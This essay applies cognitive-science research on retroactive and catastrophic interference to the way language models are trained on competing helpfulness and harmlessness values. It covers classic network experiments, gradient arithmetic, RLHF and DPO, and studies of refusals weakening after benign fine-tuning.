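# What cognitive science on interference says about training models on competing values

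## Forgetting, conflict and how a model is trained on values

Retroactive interference is the loss of earlier learning caused by later learning. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, and in 1990 Roger Ratcliff, showed that it can take an extreme form in artificial neural networks. For instance, a network that had mastered one set of addition facts lost nearly all of them as it learned the next set. This abrupt and almost complete loss is called catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also neural networks, and developers train them on several kinds of material, some meant to make them helpful and some meant to keep them from doing harm. These aims sometimes conflict, and researchers have offered forgetting as one explanation for what goes wrong when they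 do.

### Two cases

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) further trained OLMo-2-13B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, on 1,600 mathematics word problems that had nothing to do with crime or danger. Before this training, the model complied with 1% of the harmful requests in their test. Afterwards, it complied with 24%, 25% and 36% of them in three runs of the experiment.

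In seven other models, the same mathematics training changed compliance by three percentage points or less. Other groups, however, have found that safety got worse. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) trained a version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, on the same collection of problems for much longer. Its rate of unsafe replies on one safety test rose from 10.5% to 22.9%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which kept refusing in the runs of Cao and colleagues. Whether mathematics training weakens refusals seems to depend on the model, the training recipe and probably the test.

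The other case comes from OpenAI, which had trained its model o3 to answer safe requests in full and refuse unsafe ones outright. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3 for the technical details of igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The material is common in fireworks, so the person asking might be preparing a licensed display, solving a physics exercise or planning an attack. o3 answered in full, but it refused when the wording sounded slightly more like a plan, although both versions asked for exactly the same information.

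Forgetting and conflict appear to be different phenomena. Solving a word problem does not require a model to help a bank robber, and the seven unaffected models show that one set of weights can support both good arithmetic and firm refusals. OLMo-2 could therefore have kept the refusals it lost. The fireworks request, in contrast, gives a reason to answer and a reason to hold back. Later training did not cause this conflict, and a model that remembered every example of both kinds perfectly would still need some way to decide.

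*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) uses an experiment to distinguish forgetting from conflict between tasks in agents that learn by trial and error. It compares agents that learn each task separately, all the tasks at once, or one task after another. If learning all the tasks at once works about as well as learning each separately, the tasks are compatible, and a collapse when they are learned one after another is due to forgetting. If performance suffers even when the tasks are learned together, the tasks conflict.

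Real training data do not always cause only forgetting or only conflict. Cao and colleagues note that Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons in 2024 why harmless data weaken refusals: forgetting, and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Both might contribute in the mathematics case. Every worked solution is also an example of a request followed by a full answer, so training on 1,600 of them may teach the model to comply a little more, as well as to do arithmetic.

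### Weights, hidden layers and gradient steps

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. The standard beginner's example is a network that reads handwritten digits. In 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, each digit is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. These values are the activities of the first row of units, the input layer. The last row, the output layer, has one unit for each possible digit. The rows in between are hidden layers, and the network in Sanderson and Pullen's *Neural Networks* (2017) has two. Each connection between units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on that connection, adds the results and a constant of its own, and passes the sum through a simple function. The pattern of activity that an input produces inside the network is the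 input's representation.

Learning means changing the weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the desired one, and calculus gives the direction in which each weight should move to make the loss smaller. Moving all the weights a little in that direction is a gradient step:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

A toy network might have a single weight of 0.5 that multiplies its input. If the input is 2, the output is 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 4, and the slope of that error with respect to the weight is −8. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises to 0.9 and the output to 1.8, which is closer to 3. Training a language model adjusts billions of weights in this way at once. The model's input is a stretch of text, and its output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word)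 that might come next.

Training computes the slope only from the examples in the current batch. If those are all mathematics problems, the slope doesn't account for refusals, so the step can change a weight that refusals depend on, even if that makes refusals worse.

This is why the order of training matters. In sequential training, a network learns one body of material and then another, without going back. Interleaved training mixes examples of both throughout. Machine-learning papers more commonly call this joint training, as *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) does. Both methods can use exactly the same examples. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that a network that forgets under sequential training can learn both tasks when they are interleaved, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

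*Continual Learning in Neural Networks* defines catastrophic forgetting as the complete erasure of earlier knowledge. The mathematics case does not meet that definition, since OLMo-2 still refused most harmful requests. If forgetting is the cause at all, this is a case of partial retroactive interference.

### Interference in people

The vocabulary of interference comes from research on human memory. According to Kliegl and Bäuml's *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* (2021), Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker were the first to demonstrate retroactive interference, in which people remember material less well if they study something else afterwards. In the classic experiment since then, participants learn *house–rent* in a first list of word pairs and *house–lease* in a second. When they later see *house* and try to recall its partner from the first list, they do worse than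 they do on pairs whose cue word did not return in the second list. In proactive interference, earlier learning harms the recall of what came later, as when the first list makes it harder to recall the partner from the second. People who use the same car park every day experience both kinds when they struggle to recall yesterday's space after parking in a new one, or think of yesterday's space while looking for the car today.

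Psychologists long argued over what happens to the first list. One theory held that both partners stay intact in memory and compete when *house* appears, and the stronger one wins. If competition were the only cause of forgetting, people's failures should be mostly answers from the wrong list. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* (Cox, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes Melton and Irwin's early test of this prediction. Wrong-list answers accounted for only a small part of the loss, and they became rarer as people practised the second list more. Melton and Irwin concluded that some unlearning of the first list must occur as well. When a language model stops refusing, it is similarly unclear whether the old learning is gone or merely outcompeted.

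The human findings are an awkward guide to networks for two reasons. The first is that interference in people can depend on how much time has passed since learning. Cox and colleagues found retroactive interference when they tested people straight after the second list, but not when they tested them a day later. A network's weights, by contrast, do not change after the last gradient step unless it is trained further.

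The other feature is the experimenter's instruction about which list to recall from. Without it, the task has no solution, because *house* has two correct partners. The instruction is a context cue, a part of the input that indicates which of two rules applies. With it, a person or a network can in principle keep both answers. The fireworks request had no reliable context cue, and o3's behaviour changed with small differences in phrasing.

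### How values enter a language model

A "value" here is a trained tendency to prefer some answers to others. A model can have a value in this sense whether or not it holds convictions or understands why an answer is better.

Developers begin by training a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, in a helpful or a vicious way, and further training narrows that range. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects requests with good answers and takes gradient steps that make those answers more probable. For its newer safety training, OpenAI uses models to produce these examples, as Yuan and colleagues explain. One model receives a request together with the company's written safety policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model filters out the unsafe answers. OpenAI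 then trains the model on the original requests paired with the remaining reasoning and answers, but without the policy, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

Good answers are hard to write and easier to recognise, which is why developers also collect comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic did it. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a model, and at each turn they saw two possible replies and picked one. The researchers then trained a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model's prediction that a person will prefer A is

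P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a chance of about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the weights so that these predictions match the choices people made.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and gradient steps make high-scoring answers more likely. Bai and colleagues also subtracted a small penalty from the score when the model's answers drifted far from those it would have given at the start. No person judges the answers at this stage, so the reward model's errors about people's preferences can pass into the language model.

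Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model itself on the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Each gradient step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those from a frozen copy of the model made before this stage. Llama 3.1, one of the models Cao and colleagues tested, went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO.

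A finished chat model has therefore been trained under both arrangements. The stages come one after another, and a customer may add one more, as with the mathematics problems. Within a stage, developers can mix examples of helpfulness and harmlessness.

### What "helpful" and "harmless" mean in the data

Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness for themselves, without defining either term, and collected a separate set of comparisons for each. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for help with any task that text could handle and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model, for example by asking it to help plan a robbery, and chose the *more harmful* reply. The researchers then counted the other reply as the better one in training. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

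So "helpful" means whatever these workers preferred when they wanted something done, and "harmless" means whatever they rejected when they were trying to cause trouble. When the researchers reviewed their workforce, about 20 people had supplied some 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The data is still widely used. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, counted more than 28,000 monthly downloads in October 2026 and more than 500 public reward models trained on it.

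Because the workers always picked the worse reply to a provocation, the harmlessness data contain plenty of examples of what to avoid but little guidance on what an excellent reply would be. A flat "I can't answer that" does very well on harmlessness but badly on helpfulness if the request was legitimate. In Tanwar and Atanasova's example of a request about email, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored a refusal higher, while one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the informative answer higher.

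In OpenAI's newer scheme, Yuan and colleagues score safety from 0 to 1 by how well an answer follows a written policy, with severe violations at 0. They also score helpfulness from 0 to 1, and an answer can earn that score either by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider interests through safe alternatives and a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product of the two scores, so an answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward however useful it is, and a safe but useless one gets very little. A reply to the fireworks request that withholds the circuit details but points to the relevant safety standards can score well on both counts here. Under the crowdworkers' comparisons, the same reply would be judged on helpfulness against one that simply gave the numbers. Part of the conflict between the two values therefore comes from how developers measure them, and changing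 the measure can reduce it without any change in the network.

This section is about how much of the trouble with competing values is interference in the psychologists' sense, and how much is real disagreement between the things developers ask for. It starts with the experiments of 1989 and 1990, then covers why new learning damages old, the theory of how brains avoid the damage, and remedies that mix old material with new. Next come studies of people and networks that learn two rules for one object. The section ends with language models that learn values in sequence, models whose old behaviour may only be hidden, and models that learn competing values together.

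## The experiments of McCloskey and Cohen and of Ratcliff

To judge whether a network forgets too much, we need to know how much people forget. McCloskey and Cohen took their benchmark from a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, which has the same design as the *house–rent* and *house–lease* lists. *APECS* (McLaren, 1993) describes the procedure. People learned eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as *dax–regal*, until they could supply every adjective. They then learned a second list with the same syllables and new adjectives, such as *dax–keen*, until they got more than 90% right. Psychologists call the two lists A–B and A–C, because the first term stays the same and the second changes. When tested again on the first list, people could give about half of the adjectives. Results from control groups suggested that time alone did not explain the loss.

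People lost half of the A–B pairs while learning the A–C pairs, but *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the decline as relatively gradual. McCloskey and Cohen noted that people in such experiments almost never unlearn a list completely. A good model of human memory should therefore forget the first list gradually and still recall a fair part of it when its recall of the second is nearly perfect.

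### Ones and twos

In the 1980s, many psychologists modelled the mind with small neural networks, an approach they called connectionism. They usually trained these networks by backpropagation, which passes the error backwards from the output to calculate how it changes with each weight, including those in hidden layers. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, explain part of the appeal. Every example changes the same weights, so the network's behaviour reflects all its training at once. Theories of how people read words aloud and how children learn past tenses relied on this.

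Most of these models used interleaved training. McCloskey and Cohen thought this unrealistic, since a child learning arithmetic meets the easy problems first. Researchers already knew that new learning disturbed old learning when such networks were trained sequentially, but McCloskey and Cohen complained, in a passage French quotes, that the interference "is sometimes described as if it were mild and/or readily avoided".

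McCloskey and Cohen's first network added pairs of digits. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, and every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, for a total of 2,600 weights. Each digit in a problem had 12 input units, of which three neighbouring ones were active: the first three for 0, the second to fourth for 1, and so on. The other four input units indicated the operation. The output units used the same code for the answer, with 12 units for the tens digit and 12 for the last digit. The problems 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 therefore shared five of their six active digit units, although the network had to produce 04 for the first and 05 for the second.

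McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 ones facts (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes through the set. They then trained it on the 17 twos facts, testing it on the ones during the training. According to Hetherington and Seidenberg, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after a second. French reports that they fell to 20% within the first five passes, 1% after five more, and zero by the fifteenth. The problems 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 were in both sets, so the network was still being trained on them, but its answers to them also went badly wrong in the first passes through the twos.

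Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network with the same settings and saw the same collapse. They removed the problems the two sets shared, which left 16 in each, and averaged over five runs instead of McCloskey and Cohen's two. The network got all 16 ones facts right before training on the twos began. It got 8.6 right after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five.

The two sets of facts, such as 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5, do not contradict each other. When McCloskey and Cohen trained the same kind of network on addition problems in random order, it learned them all. By the test from *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, the failure under sequential training is therefore due only to forgetting.

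### Two lists and a context cue

The second experiment gave the network Barnes and Underwood's task. This material does look contradictory, because *dax* goes with *regal* in one list and with *keen* in the other. McCloskey and Cohen removed the contradiction with a context cue. The input had units for the syllable and units for the current list, so "list 1 and *dax*" and "list 2 and *dax*" were different inputs with one right answer each. The cue served the same purpose as the experimenter's instruction to a human participant.

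The network learned both lists perfectly when they were mixed, but when it was trained on them in sequence, even a little training on the second destroyed nearly all of what it had learned from the first. After an amount of practice that left people with half of the first list, the network retained almost none of it. When given *dax* with the cue for list 1, it tended to produce the answer from list 2. McLaren reports that McCloskey and Cohen got the same outcome when they spread each syllable, adjective and list cue over many units, so the result did not depend on giving each word its own unit.

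The cue didn't protect the first list because it was always on while the network learned that list, so nothing in the training required the network to make *regal* depend on the cue as well as on *dax*. When the second list began, *regal* became a wrong answer to *dax*, and training suppressed it. McLaren reproduced the effect with lists of only two pairs and traced it to this suppression, which the network could not undo when the first cue came back. Alternating between the lists produced a different arrangement of weights, in which *regal* needed both *dax* and the list 1 cue. So even when a cue that shows which rule applies is present from the start, a network may not learn to use it until it has trained on both rules together.

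McCloskey and Cohen tried several ways to reduce the forgetting. They changed the number of hidden units and the learning rate, which is the step size in the weight formula. They trained the network on the first list well past mastery, froze some of the weights, and replaced the target values of 0.1 and 0.9 with 0 and 1. None of these changes brought the forgetting down to a human level. Hetherington and Seidenberg got much the same results with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units, which is further evidence that the network wasn't simply too small.

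McCloskey and Cohen concluded that some interference will occur whenever new learning alters weights that encode old knowledge, and that more new learning does more damage. They found the interference catastrophic only when they trained networks sequentially.

### Ratcliff's recognition networks

The next year, Ratcliff reported a similar problem with a different kind of memory, recognition. In a recognition experiment, people study a series of items and later say whether a given item was among them. They don't have to produce an answer from memory, so one might expect the task to be easier.

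In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) modelled recognition with encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input patterns as output. He treated a close match between input and output as a sign that the network had studied the item, and a poor match as a sign that the item was new. The networks studied items one after another, as people do in recognition experiments, and Ratcliff then tested what they had retained.

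In both small and large networks, even one learning trial on something new caused a significant loss of well-learned items. The output for an old item was often a blend of that item and the newer one. Larger networks retained items somewhat better when they had learned them in groups (for example, A and B together, then C and D together) than when they had learned them singly, but they still forgot a great deal. Adding hidden units did not help here either.

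Ratcliff also found that the networks did not get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones, a problem that McCloskey and Cohen had not looked for. People get better at this the more they study a list, but in Ratcliff's networks the ability either declined with learning or rose and fell. Ratcliff added output units to signal "old" or "new", but they became active for every input. Adding a context pattern, like the one McCloskey and Cohen used for their lists, didn't improve discrimination either.

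French, drawing on an analysis by Sharkey and Sharkey, describes one way a network can fail to discriminate between studied and new items. A network that has learned to copy enough patterns may become able to copy anything. It then reproduces both studied and new items almost perfectly, so the quality of the copy no longer distinguishes them. French calls this catastrophic remembering. Interleaved training does not fix it, and training on a large, representative set can even cause it.

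### The verdict on models of memory

Both papers were about psychology. A standard backpropagation network trained in strict sequence is clearly the wrong model of how people learn lists, and even the critics agreed about this for recognition. Hetherington and Seidenberg disputed how much McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic experiments could prove, but they called Ratcliff's work impressive. Ratcliff compared the networks with a large body of findings about people and varied the models systematically, and every version behaved unlike a person. His training was also realistic, because recognition experiments present simple, unrelated items in strict order, fast enough to limit rehearsal.

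The papers did not settle whether storing many memories in one set of weights was itself the cause of catastrophic interference. Hetherington and Seidenberg pointed out that each simulation, including their own, tested only one of very many possible combinations of network, learning rule and training schedule. Other combinations gave different results. French lists several memory models, including CHARM and TODAM, that also store overlapping patterns together but lose the old ones gradually.

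McLaren proposed keeping the layered network and changing the learning rule. Under the new rule, hidden units compete to handle each pair, and the winner's outgoing weights hardly change afterward. If the winner's output later becomes wrong, training mostly makes that unit harder to activate instead of changing those weights. A network using this rule learned two lists of eight pairs in sequence and met the strict 0.1 standard on every pair. Catastrophic interference therefore comes from combining plain backpropagation with sequential training. Language models still learn by gradient steps on shared weights, so that combination applies to them.

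The contrast with living brains is also less clear-cut, because French reports a study that he takes as a possible case of catastrophic forgetting in rats. The rats learned to press a lever for food after a fixed delay, which was first 40 seconds, then 8, then 40 again. They adjusted to the last change no faster than to the first, as if the original learning had gone. Rats that had learned both delays together, with food coming sometimes at 8 seconds and sometimes at 40, could later switch quickly between them. French notes that a simple backpropagation network would behave in almost the same way.

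The evidence is indirect, because it rests on how quickly the rats relearned. The rats' situation also differs from the addition problems. When the delay changed from 40 seconds to 8, the old rule became false, and the rats had no signal to show which rule applied. Even an animal with a perfect memory should have changed its behaviour, but that doesn't explain why the rats took so long to relearn the old delay.

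### Scoring and schedule

Some critics suspected that the networks had forgotten less than the scores indicated. According to French, the two original studies measured exact recognition, counting an item as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its original target. A network with 24 output units could therefore get 23 of them right and still fail the item.

This objection explains only part of the result. McCloskey and Cohen also used a more lenient standard, "best match", which counts an answer as correct if the output is closer to the correct pattern than to the pattern for any other answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg scored their replication this way, and the ones facts still fell from 16 correct to 2.8, so most outputs were now closer to a wrong answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg's better argument was that the network relearned the ones faster than it learned an unfamiliar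 set, a sign of savings, though French adds that later work found cases of deeper forgetting.

Hetherington and Seidenberg also objected to the training schedule, because no school teaches all the ones facts and then drops them for good before moving on to the twos. Arithmetic books order problems roughly by the size of the answer, and they keep old problems on the practice sheets while introducing new problems. In a simulation closer to this, the network trained first on the ones alone, then on the twos through fives in overlapping stages, with the ones left out of the last stage. After 35 further passes and 2,730 trials on other problems, it still got 91% of the ones right.

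This is a persuasive point about schools, but it does not make the network a good model of Barnes and Underwood's participants, who learned one list and then the other and still remembered half of the first. The most interesting result comes from the last stage, when the ones were no longer in the training set but the network still answered them correctly. By then it had been trained on a broad sample of addition problems. Perhaps it had learned something about addition in general that later sums did not disturb.

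### Networks that already know something

McRae and Hetherington pursued this idea in 1993. The networks in the original experiments started from small random weights, so they had learned nothing before the first list. But an adult who learns *dax–regal* already knows thousands of words, and a child who starts on the twos already knows how to count.

McRae and Hetherington trained a network on a random sample of items from a domain before giving it new items from that domain in sequence. In domains with a good deal of internal structure, catastrophic interference disappeared. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a workshop report, describes the pretraining set as a large body of items of the same type as the later ones, and the measure of forgetting as savings. French's intuitive explanation is that a random sample from a regular domain is enough for the network to capture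 the domain's regularities. A new item then looks much like items the network already handles, so learning it takes little change to the weights. Brousse and Smolensky had reached a similar conclusion in 1989 for domains such as language, where a limited stock of parts combines into many different items.

McRae and Hetherington's finding seems to me the most serious of the objections, and later work on much bigger networks supports it. *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* compares

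 large pretrained networks with networks that started from random weights. The pretrained ones resisted forgetting significantly better, and *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* reports that the advantage grew with the size of the network and of its pretraining data. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* describes something similar without any special mechanism: a standard network that learned one visual task after another lost less of its old knowledge as its experience of the domain grew.

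A chat model resembles McRae and Hetherington's networks more than McCloskey and Cohen's, since it is trained on an enormous amount of text before it is trained to refuse. This may partly explain why seven of the eight models that Cao and colleagues trained on mathematics problems barely changed. But pretraining doesn't fully protect a model. OLMo-2 also had extensive pretraining, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* still says that deep networks in general almost completely lack the human ability to learn continually.

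Pretraining helps when new items follow the same regularities as old ones, but some items don't. Barnes and Underwood's pairs were arbitrary, so knowing English doesn't help predict that *dax* goes with *regal*. Exceptions are even harder because they closely resemble old inputs but need quite different outputs, which French describes as the kind of problem most likely to cause catastrophic forgetting.

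Hetherington and Seidenberg found interference in a network that had already learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable English words, including *tint*. They then trained it 20 times on *pint*, which has almost the same spelling but a different vowel sound, and its pronunciation of *tint* got worse. Two more trials on *tint* repaired the damage. Safety training contains many similar pairs. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program and one about how to kill a neighbour can share most of their words, but the model has to answer the first and refuse the second.

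## Why learning one thing damages another

Training on *pint* worsened the network's pronunciation of *tint* because it computes both pronunciations with many of the same weights. The arithmetic of a gradient step shows when sharing weights hurts and when it helps.

### The effect of one step on another task

Suppose a network has learned task A and now takes one gradient step on task B. L_A and L_B are its losses on the two tasks, and η is the step size. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. The step subtracts η∇L_B from the weights. To estimate what this does to A, multiply the change in each weight by the slope of A's loss for that weight, and add up the results:

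change in L_A ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the products. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the formula from a Taylor expansion, which here treats the loss as a straight slope over the short distance the weights move.

A weight contributes to the sum only if it matters to both tasks. If raising it would lower both losses, or raise both, its product is positive and changing it for B helps A. If raising it would lower one loss and raise the other, the product is negative and changing it for B harms A. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines two examples as showing transfer if the total is positive and interference if it is negative. The formula is symmetrical, so a step on A would affect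 B in the same way. The paper also describes a trade-off, in which sharing more weights lets two examples help or harm each other more, while keeping them on separate weights prevents both.

The formula describes one small step, so a conflict at one moment does not mean that two tasks will harm each other in the long run. *ForkMerge* (2023) studied networks trained on an extra task to improve their performance on a target task. It found that conflicting gradients were not strongly correlated with worse final performance, and that performance sometimes suffered more when the gradients agreed closely. One reason is that the gradients are computed on training examples, while final performance is measured on new ones. Conflict slows learning of the training examples, but it can also stop a network from fitting them too closely.

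### Overlapping representations

French traced catastrophic forgetting largely to overlap between the hidden representations of old and new items. Overlap matters because the gradient for each weight is the activity coming in through that connection multiplied by an error signal from the output. If a hidden unit is inactive for *pint*, training on *pint* doesn't change the weights leading out of it. If the unit is active for both *pint* and *tint*, training on *pint* changes those weights, which also changes the output for *tint*.

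Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, work this out for linear networks, whose units only multiply and add. After one small step on a new item, each layer changes the output for an old item by about

η × (overlap of the two items' activity entering the layer) × (the new item's error, as transmitted by the layers above)

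and the total change is the sum over the layers. The overlap is the dot product of the two activity patterns, which is zero if the items use entirely different units. In McCloskey and Cohen's addition network, where the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 were nearly the same, each step that moved the answer to 2 + 3 towards 05 tended to move the answer to 1 + 3 towards 05 as well.

The analysis also has some predictive value in ordinary nonlinear networks. Bindra and Panwar calculated these layer-by-layer effects in image-recognition networks before any new learning, and the results correlated at 0.79 with the interference that each stage of the network later caused.

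French tried to reduce the overlap. His method, activation sharpening, slightly raised the activity of the most active hidden units for each item and lowered the rest, so that each item relied on only a few units. This considerably reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many items. But networks with such sparse representations generalised less well to new items, because generalisation also depends on overlap. The overlap that lets training on *pint* damage performance on *tint* should also let training on *mint* improve it.

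### A unit with two weights

A single unit is enough to show how learning one task damages another. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. Both weights start at 0. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the target is 1. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the target is 0.

| Training | Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
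| A only | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B interleaved | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Training on A and then B halves the unit's output on A, although the weights (0, 1) satisfy both tasks. The second input is 0 in task B, so B's gradient for w₂ is always 0. Training on B lowers w₁, which A depends on, but never raises w₂ to compensate. When the mixture includes A's examples, training on them raises w₂.

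Once the unit has fully learned A, all the slopes of A's loss are zero, so the formula predicts that the first step on B won't harm A. With a step size of 0.1 and squared error as the loss, that step lowers w₁ from 0.5 to 0.4 and A's output from 1 to 0.9. A's gradient is now (−0.2, −0.2) and B's is (0.8, 0). Their dot product is −0.16, so the formula predicts that the next step will raise A's loss by 0.016. The actual rise is about 0.022, because the formula is only approximate for a step of this size.

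Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed linear models of any size in this way. When such a model trains on a task to completion, its weights move to the nearest point that solves the task, which gives exactly the weights in the table. If the unit trains on A and then B again, its output for A ends at 0.75 instead of 0.5, and after another round at 0.875. Evron and colleagues proved that forgetting shrinks towards zero when a model cycles repeatedly through a set of tasks that one set of weights can solve. Without such repetition, some sequences of tasks cause the maximum possible forgetting.

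They also found that a single pass through two tasks does the most damage when the tasks are moderately similar. If the tasks' inputs are at right angles, learning one task does not affect the other. If the inputs point in the same direction and the tasks are compatible, learning one teaches the other. For two tasks of one example each, the worst angle is 45 degrees, as between the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0).

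### Two answers to one input

Now suppose that the input (1, 1) has a target of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. If helpfulness is trained first, the weights go to (0.5, 0.5) and then back to (0, 0), so the final output is 0. In the opposite order the final output is 1, so either way sequential training keeps only what was learned last.

Interleaving does not solve this problem. With equal numbers of helpful and harmless examples, the output settles at 0.5, where the two gradients cancel. With three helpful examples for every harmless one, it settles at 0.75. Adding more weights would not help either, because the same input always produces the same output. A language model outputs probabilities, so if it learned from equal numbers of answers and refusals to the same request, it would tend to refuse about half the time.

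A third input can serve as a context cue, set to 0 when helpfulness should take priority and 1 when harmlessness should. The weights (0.5, 0.5, −1) give an output of 1 for the input (1, 1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1, 1), which satisfies both demands.

Sequential training still doesn't reach these weights. After the first lesson they are (0.5, 0.5, 0), because the cue was 0 throughout. In the second lesson all three inputs are active, so training lowers their weights equally, to about (0.17, 0.17, −0.33). The output for the first lesson falls from 1 to 0.33. McCloskey and Cohen's list cue failed to protect the first list for a similar reason.

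Training can leave a model giving the wrong answer to an input it once got right in three cases. In overwriting, the lessons are compatible and only the order of training does the damage. Incompatible demands require different outputs for inputs the model cannot tell apart, so no training schedule can satisfy both. The third case falls between these two: the demands are compatible only given a cue, and a network can satisfy both if the cue is in the input and training teaches the network to use it.

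### Sorting a real case

Training on both lessons together, as in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, can identify overwriting. If the model still does badly, the lessons may conflict, or the model may be too small or need more training.

The errors help distinguish these explanations. Incompatible demands cause errors on the inputs where the lessons disagree, and the outputs there shift with the proportions of the mixture, as the toy unit's output moved from 0.5 to 0.75. The next test is to label each example with the lesson that applies and train again. If the model then succeeds on both lessons, the demands were incompatible only because it had no cue for which one applied.

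The cue must also be available when people use the model. A developer could label each fireworks question in the training data as coming from a licensed display operator or an attacker, and a model could learn to treat the two groups differently. But a real user's message has no such reliable label, so o3 would still have difficulty with the fireworks request.

### Similar rules in people and networks

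In the toy unit, the damage depends on how much the two inputs overlap. In a network with hidden layers, two tasks with entirely different inputs can still interfere, because the network may represent them in the same way. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 305 people and 305 matching networks.

In task A, the participants learned where six fictional plants grew on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The rule was a fixed angle between the two locations. For example, every plant's winter location might be 120 degrees clockwise from its summer location. Task B had six new plants, and nobody told the participants that a new task had begun. The angle stayed the same in the Same group (103 people), shifted by 30 degrees in the Near group (101) and shifted by 180 degrees in the Far group (101).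 Everyone then went back to the plants of task A, this time without feedback on the winter locations.

Holton and colleagues measured transfer by comparing winter accuracy at the end of task A with accuracy at the start of task B. The Same and Near groups did better on this measure than the Far group, by 1.33 and 0.93 standard deviations respectively. Interference was the probability that a person used rule B after returning to task A. The similar rule that helped the Near group with task B also led to more interference than in the Far group, by 0.53 standard deviations. This comparison left out the 14% of people in the two groups who never learned rule B.

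The networks showed the same pattern in a more extreme form. Each had one hidden layer and received the same plants in the same order as its human partner, 100 times. When they returned to task A, the Near networks applied rule B to its plants, while the Far networks went back to rule A without interference.

Every plant had its own input unit, so the inputs for the two tasks didn't overlap. The interference came from the hidden layer, where the Near networks represented both sets of plants in the same two dimensions. The shared weights from the hidden layer to the output encoded the rule, so changing the rule for the new plants changed it for the old ones too. The Far networks represented the new plants in two additional dimensions, at right angles to the first two.

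The choice of 180 degrees partly explains why the separation was so clean. The networks output each location as a pair of coordinates. For two plants with the same summer location, the Far rule makes the winter coordinates opposites. The matching summer coordinates and opposite winter coordinates cancel, so the dot product of the two targets is zero. With a shift of 30 degrees, the dot product is still 93% of its maximum. The Far networks therefore had to learn output patterns unlike any they had produced before, and their loss barely changed at first. Bindra and Panwar's theory predicts this delay for linear networks when both the input and the required output are new, because the gradient is close to zero in every layer.

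### Lumpers and splitters

The average for the Near group combines two distinct patterns. When they returned to task A, some people used rule B and others went back to rule A, with few in between. Holton and colleagues called the first group lumpers and the second splitters, terms Darwin used for naturalists who merged species and those who divided them. Of the 80 people in this analysis, 38 were lumpers.

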